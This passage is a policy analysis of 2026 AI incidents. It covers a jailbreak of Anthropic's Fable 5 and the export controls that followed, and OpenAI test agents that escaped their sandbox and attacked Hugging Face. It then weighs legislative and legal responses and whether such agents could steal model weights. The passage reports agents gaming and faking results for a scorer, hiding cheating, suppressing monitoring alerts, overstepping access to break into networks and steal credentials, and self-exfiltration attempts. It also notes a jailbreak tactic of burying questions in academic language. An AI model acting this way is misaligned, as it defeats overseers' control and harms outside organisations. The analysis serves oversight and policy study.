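Many outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the severity. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. On her company's site, she called for the government to lift the controls. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

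### A limit on foreigners for a flaw open to everyone

The order restricted only foreigners, but a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so an American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a Russian spy. The order would also have stopped Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the models while they worked on a fix. In practice it blocked the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign and so withdrew the model from everyone. The request that Sacks described, to fix Fable 5 or take it down, suited the problem much better than the order that followed.

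Export controls are better suited to weight exfiltration, because the weights do leave the developer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers from the model, and any use of the running model. The weights were the clearest fit for export law. But customers use Fable 5 over the internet while its weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights alone would have affected some foreign employees and no ordinary users.

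Dangerous answers might count as controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to build or use something the rules already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory is the one most relevant to jailbreaks, which are a way of getting such answers. But Lutnick's order did not identify any such answers and applied to the models as a whole.

Commerce therefore had to treat use of the model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this approach novel. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

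Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order based on distillation. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, letting the company use the model might be much like handing it over. The essay finds this unconvincing as a legal argument. Skilled people can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The argument is stronger as policy, because cutting off access would hinder distillation. But distillation requires no jailbreak, so this would be a different reason for the order.

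Limiting who could use the model made more sense for Mythos 5. Its users did not need a jailbreak to get its hacking skills, so its main protection was Anthropic's choice of partners, which officials had begun to doubt. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

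*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. If the report is right, the government used a single order to deal with both a jailbreak of another model and doubts about who was using Mythos.

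### How the order ended

The government restored access to the two models separately. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. His letter did not mention Fable 5. So the government first released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to users it had approved, and kept the better-guarded Fable 5 offline.

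Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block Amazon's technique. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. None of these commitments limits foreign users. But Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, still gave a new evaluation of "diversion risks" as the reason for withdrawing the controls.

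This sequence makes sense if officials wanted Mythos 5's users vetted and Fable 5's filter repaired. Those are sensible remedies for two different problems, but companies could not tell from the published letters which problem would trigger another order. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so.

Government testers also seem to have thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon got past. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

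### The best case for the directive

Officials had a warning from Amazon, which had good reason not to exaggerate because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a suspension. Anthropic had said that models with Mythos's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was such a model with filters added. Once someone had bypassed the filters, officials could not know within a day whether the technique would stay narrow or lead to a broader one. In that time, attackers might have written exploits that no later fix could delete, whereas the government could reverse a suspension.

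Officials had no law specifically for recalling an AI model, but an export letter takes effect immediately. Loveless pointed out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology with both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown also thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world.

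This is a reasonable case for taking Fable 5 offline for everyone for a few days. It is a weaker case for the order Lutnick issued, and weaker still for 18 days of controls. Checking whether other models could do the same things would have been a quick way to judge the danger, and several could. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a threat because none had reached the level of Mythos, but Amazon's technique had not unlocked that level of ability either.

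Some critics suspected a political motive because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to the company raised "serious questions" about its reasons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public satisfaction, which Rozenshtein quoted, added to the suspicion. Sacks denied any connection. Given the warnings from Amazon and other companies, officials probably did not invent the concern, though the earlier dispute may have affected how they responded to it.

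Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that Anthropic had described its product as a munition until the government believed it. This may help explain the government's reaction, but Anthropic's warnings were about what the model could do without its safeguards, and the Amazon report had not shown anyone getting the model to do those things.

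### What House members asked and saw

On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The letter does not contain the word "jailbreak", but the members asked the most useful question about one, which is whether the capability of concern was unique to a single model or also present in others that remained in public use, including open-weight models. They also asked what evidence supported the military-intelligence claim and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They sought clear criteria, which would help with jailbreaks, sandbox escapes and weight exfiltration alike.

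House members also saw jailbroken models in 2026, according to an account on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. The account mentions a common way to get past a model's refusals, which is to bury a forbidden question in dense academic language. Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, found it extraordinary that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

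If any of those tools were downloaded models that had been retrained not to refuse requests, better filters on commercial products would not help, but protecting likely targets might.

### Senator Cantwell and the case for federal testing

Senator Maria Cantwell raised the Hugging Face attack at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI and telecommunications on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), shows that she first described the incident correctly, saying that a model "broke out of the sandbox" and attacked Hugging Face. Her next sentence was about AI designing viruses and biological weapons, and she later added uranium enrichment and triggers for nuclear bombs.

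Those dangers come from people misusing a model's help, which refusals and filters are meant to prevent. A stronger sandbox would not stop a user from asking about pathogens. OpenAI had switched its filters off for the test in which its agents reached the internet, so better filters would not have stopped them.

Cantwell's main remedy was testing by federal agencies. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release about the hearing, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, mentions the national laboratories and experts in cyber security, biology and nuclear security. They could tell whether a model gives dangerous help and how easily someone could jailbreak it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. More tests would create more opportunities for an escape unless the testers had secure sandboxes, and a government body is not automatically better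 at securing them. Two days before the hearing, UK AISI had discovered that an agent in one of its own tests was attacking a real software project.

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte said he wanted adequate resources for the US body that assesses leading models, according to *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026). Those resources would be relevant to the failure if the body also inspected how companies contain their tests.

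Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, the witness Cantwell was questioning, distinguished more clearly between the dangers, saying that each threat on Cantwell's list had "its own supply chain and ecosystem". Someone making a biological weapon, for instance, also needs biological agents and perhaps a laboratory that takes orders online, so governments can intervene there as well as at the model. Ramzanali also recommended hardening critical infrastructure, which would help against an attack by an escaped agent or by a person with a jailbroken model.

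Cantwell suggested looking at how non-proliferation agreements had worked. These agreements try to stop dangerous materials and knowledge from spreading, so they are more relevant to the theft of model weights than to an agent escaping from a test.

### The five senators' letter

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about both episodes. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), describes both accurately. The senators wrote that OpenAI's models "escaped their testing environment" and compromised another company's network without being told to. They attributed the June order to an undisclosed concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". They also noted that American models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack, so the company had to use a Chinese one. Governments should consider this drawback of filters before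 demanding stricter ones.

The letter's sixth question asks how officials will distinguish one-off jailbreaks and fixable flaws from "capabilities that create unacceptable risk". This is the clearest acknowledgment in any of these letters that a jailbreak alone doesn't prove a model is dangerous. Officials with a policy that made this distinction would probably have treated Fable 5 differently in June.

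The remedies the senators sought fit the jailbreak episode much better than the escape. They cited OpenAI's incident as a "dramatic example" of the risks, but nearly all of their nine questions were about how the government restricts access to models. They asked for published standards, a way for companies to appeal and protection for allied users. None of the questions was about sandboxes, monitoring during tests or the security of weights. The title of the accompanying press release, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), reflects the same priority. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, but a reader might conclude that a better process for releasing models would prevent another such attack.

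### A power to shut models down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's disclosure. According to a news report republished by Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. This definition covers the Hugging Face attack. It might also cover a jailbreak, because a developer does not intend its model to help someone who tricks it.

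Lieu described the problem as a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", but the agents had escaped a sandbox. "Guardrails" usually means refusals and filters, which OpenAI had turned off.

The Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) adds that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. OpenAI already had that ability in July, because the models ran on its own computers. On 19 July, it began stopping the test more than five hours after its monitoring tool raised an alert. A legal duty to keep that ability would not have shortened the delay, though a duty to act on certain alerts might have.

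A shutdown power would be most useful if a company had noticed a large escape but was reluctant to stop it. It would not help against stolen weights running on a thief's computers. Lieu tied the urgency to closed-weight models, which their developers can still switch off.

### The letters from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken stronger action once researchers knew what the agents were doing. He asked 16 questions and requested documents on the incident and the company's internal policies. These requests suit the failure well because only OpenAI can fill the gaps in the public record.

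In his letter, Hawley also linked the break-in to AI researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley then asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue". Liability could compensate a company like Hugging Face and give developers a reason to build better sandboxes. It is a poor remedy for extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim. The incident is evidence that agents can escape and do damage while pursuing a test score, but extinction would take many further steps that the incident did not involve.

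Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, complained in a letter of 9 September that OpenAI had limited the independent investigation by METR and Redwood, and asked whether the company had refused them any data (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). He proposed mandatory independent auditing, which his own bill would require. An audit could show whether a company's sandboxes and monitors work, and what happened after they failed, although it would not itself contain an agent.

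Blumenthal raised an incident that OpenAI's August report had not covered. Researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks through an abandoned German website, writing nearly 20,000 posts. In his letter, he treated this as part of the same failure of "safeguards and containment". If OpenAI had meant those agents to be offline, it was a sandbox escape. If OpenAI had allowed them to browse the web, they misused permitted access, and a stronger sandbox alone would not have helped. Blumenthal asked for a list of every website the agents had used, but to settle which of these happened, OpenAI would also need to say what access each agent was supposed to have.

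Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had released Astra after finding it "less monitorable" than earlier models. His question was about detection, which matters for every kind of unauthorised action by an agent. Astra had behaved better than its predecessor when OpenAI tempted it with forbidden targets, but that result is less reassuring if it is harder to see why the model behaved well. Blumenthal did not specifically ask whether agents had reached any model's weights, which is the largest gap in what OpenAI has disclosed about July.

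### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026) reported on the five witnesses' testimony in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The hearing's title could cover agents that escape and agents that people use as weapons, and the witnesses discussed both.

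| Witness | Problem described | Remedy proposed | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter, METR | Agents cheating on a test, hiding it and attacking Hugging Face along the way | None reported | – |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Models that knowingly deceive people | Independent evaluation throughout development, more monitoring, reasoning that people can inspect | Yes, including for internal tests |
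| Paul Ohm, Georgetown University | Harm by agents when nobody intended it | Strict liability for injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Partly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI systems building their successors with little human supervision | None reported | – |
| Kurt Gaudette, Dragos | Attackers using AI against utilities | Better sharing of information and a clear federal contact during attacks | Yes, for misuse by people |

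Painter said that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on the test and hide the cheating. This description is much more informative than "rogue" because it identifies the agents' motive without implying that they wanted to get away from OpenAI. Painter's figures for the message board and the attack matched the investigators' report, but Liu gives the number of agents launched as about 10,000, while the report had said tens of thousands.

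Ohm explained that existing criminal law fits such cases badly because many offences require proof that a person intended the act. No one at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm whether or not anyone intended it. But Ohm proposed it for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify. Hawley's broader version, "if you break it, you pay for it," would cover Hugging Face's losses.

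Gaudette, whose company protects industrial control systems, gave an example of ordinary misuse. An AI system had directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The case involved no escaped agent, and Gaudette did not claim that it did. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for human attackers. Gaudette's proposed remedies would help utilities whether or not the attacker had used a jailbreak.

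Hobbhahn's proposals came closest to preventing another incident like OpenAI's, because they applied both before and after a model's release. Hobbhahn acknowledged that they have a technical weakness. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, and researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said that training another model to translate would be "a very brittle solution".

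Several senators discussed whether stricter rules would let China overtake the United States. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate freely. The argument about China is relevant to Kokotajlo's warning about AI systems that build their successors, since slowing down is one possible response, but it has little bearing on the July failures. OpenAI could have run the monitors it already had, acted on the June alert and closed the agents' route to the internet without pausing model development.

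## What incident-reporting laws count

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so its few rules on which AI failures developers must report come from the states. The first, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to state officials, it did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. It also does not require developers to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definitions in a law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice covers more types of failure.

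### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or exfiltrates them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
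2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a crime, such as theft or murder, if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

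A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

The injury requirement makes least sense for weight exfiltration, because the harm from a theft comes later, on computers the developer cannot see. Under the first clause, a developer that discovers a theft has nothing to report until somebody is hurt, which is too late for a warning to prevent the injury. Even then, the developer may never learn that the stolen copy was involved. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, so legislators clearly saw the danger, but a developer can publish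 its plan and still not report a theft.

The case for a threshold is better for loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions many times during training, and if developers had to report every attempt, the serious cases would be hard to find. Injury is a poor way to identify those cases, however. A law could instead require a report when an agent has reached somebody else's systems, which a developer can often establish from its own logs.

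### How amendments narrowed the bill

Some of these conditions were added late. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee did not name the categories, but only the clauses on weights and loss of control now require death or injury.

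Other amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers' assessments of the risks from models they use internally also became confidential. At least one amendment broadened the law. An earlier version, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, and the final law lowered the threshold to 50.

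The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, according to the analysis for the final Assembly debate, *SB 53* (2025). Their concern was reasonable, since OpenAI took five weeks after its first disclosure to publish a full account of the July attack. But SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, so the first version need not be complete.

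### Applying the clauses to the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was almost certainly right on the first three clauses.

There is no public evidence that the agents reached any model's weights. Even if they had copied weights, the first clause would not have applied unless somebody was hurt. The second clause fits what the agents did, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, as the third clause requires, but nobody died or was injured.

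The fourth clause is harder to dismiss because it does not require any harm. Some agents faked tool calls to try to fool an automated scorer, but it is debatable whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The state would also have to conclude that this deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to pass a test. But hundreds of agents had broken into a company while some of them experimented with falsifying their records, which bears on how well a developer could stop something worse.

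Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the independent investigators published their reports, when there was much less public evidence of deception. The office does not seem to have changed its position since. Its spokesperson told Mission Local for a September article that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at AI companies.

A later disclosure may fit the fourth clause better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) cites the state's claim that OpenAI said in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were apparently at work rather than in a test, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. The remaining questions would be whether the agents used deception and how much risk their behavior showed. Because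 the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Does the law exclude evaluations?

The public broadcaster KQED, like Snow, concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. But its *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a mistaken reason, that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Mission Local also described the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

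SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations only in its fourth clause, which covers deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. The evaluation must be "designed to elicit this behavior". Apollo Research's 2024 tests, which gave models a reason to deceive their developers, would probably qualify. OpenAI might argue that a hacking test such as ExploitGym invites deception, since hackers often deceive, but the agents' task was to attack specified software, not to mislead OpenAI.

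The first three clauses apply during any test. If an agent escaped from an evaluation and disrupted a hospital's computers so badly that a patient died, its developer would probably have to report a loss of control.

KQED's mistake could lead legislators to fix the wrong part of the law. Even without the exception, the injury and damage thresholds would have excluded the Hugging Face attack from the first three clauses.

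OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this. In August, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). That extension would achieve little by itself, because the law's definition of an incident does not require the model to have been released. More usefully, OpenAI described a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which would not require anyone to be hurt.

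This description covers the attack on Hugging Face and Claude's intrusions at Irregular. It leaves out the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network on 19 July, because no other organisation was involved. It would also leave out the theft of a developer's own weights. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls, but a developer can be required to have that protection without having to tell anyone when it fails.

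OpenAI made its request when California's legislative session was almost over. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

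### Where jailbreaks fit

None of SB 53's four clauses mentions jailbreaks. A jailbreak could still lead to an incident reportable under the second clause, for instance if a user tricked a model into giving expert help with a biological weapon that then killed more than 50 people.

The clause fits hacking less well, because it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal jailbreaks a model, has it write exploit code and then uses the code to do $2 billion of damage, the developer might not have to report the attack, because the criminal directed it. The developer probably would have to report the same damage if the criminal had let a jailbroken agent run unsupervised and choose its own targets.

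SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT). In June, Anthropic argued that rival models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That argument can reduce a jailbreak's grade to zero on Anthropic's severity scale, but it would fail under SB 53's exclusion unless the information was also available in a textbook or on a website.

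Leaving out jailbreaks that cause no harm is reasonable, since testers find so many. But as a result, neither Amazon's jailbreak nor the Hugging Face attack, the two events that got the most attention in Washington in the summer of 2026, was clearly reportable under the country's first AI incident-reporting law.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act will do little to change this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, with the same conditions about injury, catastrophe and evaluations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another legal summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

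The main difference is the deadline. A developer will have 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations. If the act had been in force in July, OpenAI would have had less time to report a qualifying incident, but the attack would still have fallen outside the first three clauses.

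The department can also write rules to carry out the act, a broad power that California's emergency office lacks. It could explain what "loss of control" means, but it probably could not remove the injury requirement, because that is in the act itself. Federal officials may challenge both states' laws, because President Trump has ordered agencies to oppose state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

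### The EU's five-day rule

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. The code explicitly counts exfiltration of weights as such a breach, whether by people or by the model itself, even if nobody was hurt.

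This is a much better rule for weight theft than California's, because the developer must report while there may still be time to find the copy. It also suits the Hugging Face attack, which was a serious breach on any ordinary reading. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so a report would have been due by 26 July. However, the AI Act regulates models offered on the European market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

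A five-day deadline might have been more useful in June. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert about Artifactory as a serious breach, it would have had to report it by 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Writing the report would probably have forced somebody senior to ask what the agents were doing. But the on-call staff let the test continue, and a company that does not consider a breach serious will not report it under this rule either.

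Under the code, a developer's safeguards should withstand jailbreaking. A jailbreak is not itself a reportable incident, but a developer may have to report harm or a security breach that results from one.

### Lawsuits under older laws

Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack rely on laws that do not depend on SB 53's list of incidents. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

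LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to access them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the claim as a failure to control hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were running without proper safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

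A California law in force since January 2026 helps LASST. It stops a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The June alert is evidence that staff knew agents had broken into an internal service, but much weaker evidence that they knew agents would attack Hugging Face. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI may point out that the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's.

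California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

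The complaint blames the sandbox and the monitoring for the failure, and most of the evidence supports this. It also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from its models during testing. A court should be careful with this criticism, since developers have good reason to run some tests without filters. An order requiring secure sandboxes and live monitoring would address the failure without preventing such tests.

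According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Without knowing what OpenAI counted, we can't assume that all 80 were attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The figure also doesn't show that OpenAI broke SB 53, which doesn't require a report when a loss of control injures nobody and causes no catastrophe. But the gap between 80 and 27 is a good argument for a broader duty to report.

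Bonta is asking the court to order an end to the alleged violations, the surrender of any profits from them, and a payment of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and would keep working with Bonta's office. The incidents at Irregular show that other labs do have the same problem, but this does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions.

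Four advocacy groups have made a broader claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) groups the Hugging Face attack with thousands of reported cyberattacks and "loss of control" events. Its examples include access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. An agent may be able to send a false police report through a connection it has permission to use, without escaping a sandbox. To order a remedy, a court will have to find out what each agent was allowed to do.

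### The three failures under the three regimes

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary; supports duties under the AI Act |
| **Jailbreak** | Not named; reportable if it leads to a catastrophe of a listed kind | Same as California | Not reportable by itself; resulting serious harm or a serious breach may be |
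| **Sandbox escape** | Not named; reportable as a loss of control that kills or injures, a catastrophe, or deception that meets the fourth clause | Same as California | Reportable if it leads to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **Weight exfiltration** | Named, but reportable only if it results in death or injury, or contributes to a catastrophe | Same as California | Named, and reportable without any injury |
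| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

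## What one kind of failure shows about the others

One kind of failure can be evidence about another, even when the two need different defences. For example, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox has shown skills that would also help it steal weights. The strength of the evidence depends on what the two failures have in common. In 2026, people arguing about AI incidents often treated the different kinds of failure as either identical or unrelated.

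### "It escaped, so a copy may be at large"

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks. "For all we know, the AI could still be out there," he wrote about the Hugging Face attack in *…but have the weights left the server?*, a post on his Substack. His main evidence was that models had often tried to exfiltrate themselves in experiments. To get from the escape to a copy at large, the argument needs three premises:

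1. An agent that can leave its sandbox can probably reach its weights too.
2. The barriers around the weights are similar to those around the sandbox.
3. The model has a reason to copy itself.

The skills do overlap. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, stole credentials and spread across groups of machines, and an agent trying to steal stored weights would have to do much the same. But it would then need somewhere to run the copy. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) said that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. That objection has been weaker since July, when agents avoided such checks by taking over someone else's cloud application, though the application was probably far too small to run a leading model.

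*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. But it covered only models available up to mid-2025. In a later study by Air and colleagues, agents broke into servers and launched working copies of themselves there.

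Whether the barriers are similar depends on the developer's network. At Irregular, Claude used a connection that someone had left open, on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incident is almost no evidence about the barriers around Claude's weights. OpenAI's agents got much closer to reaching model weights. By the end of 19 July they had controlled a research cluster and read hundreds of passwords and keys. They would still have needed a key that gave access to the weights, and would then have had to send out terabytes of data unnoticed.

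The premise about motive is the weakest. In the experiments Krueger had in mind, researchers gave the models a reason to copy themselves. The agents in July were trying to fool a scorer, and some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that was asked to disable the program it was supposed to attack, on condition that it accepted "permadeath". It went ahead, reasoning that the team needed the test. This is only limited evidence against a strong drive to survive, because the agent believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, and the end of one run does not threaten the model.

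However, 66 of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues classified showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. Agents that collect resources in case they are useful could come to treat a spare copy of the model as another resource.

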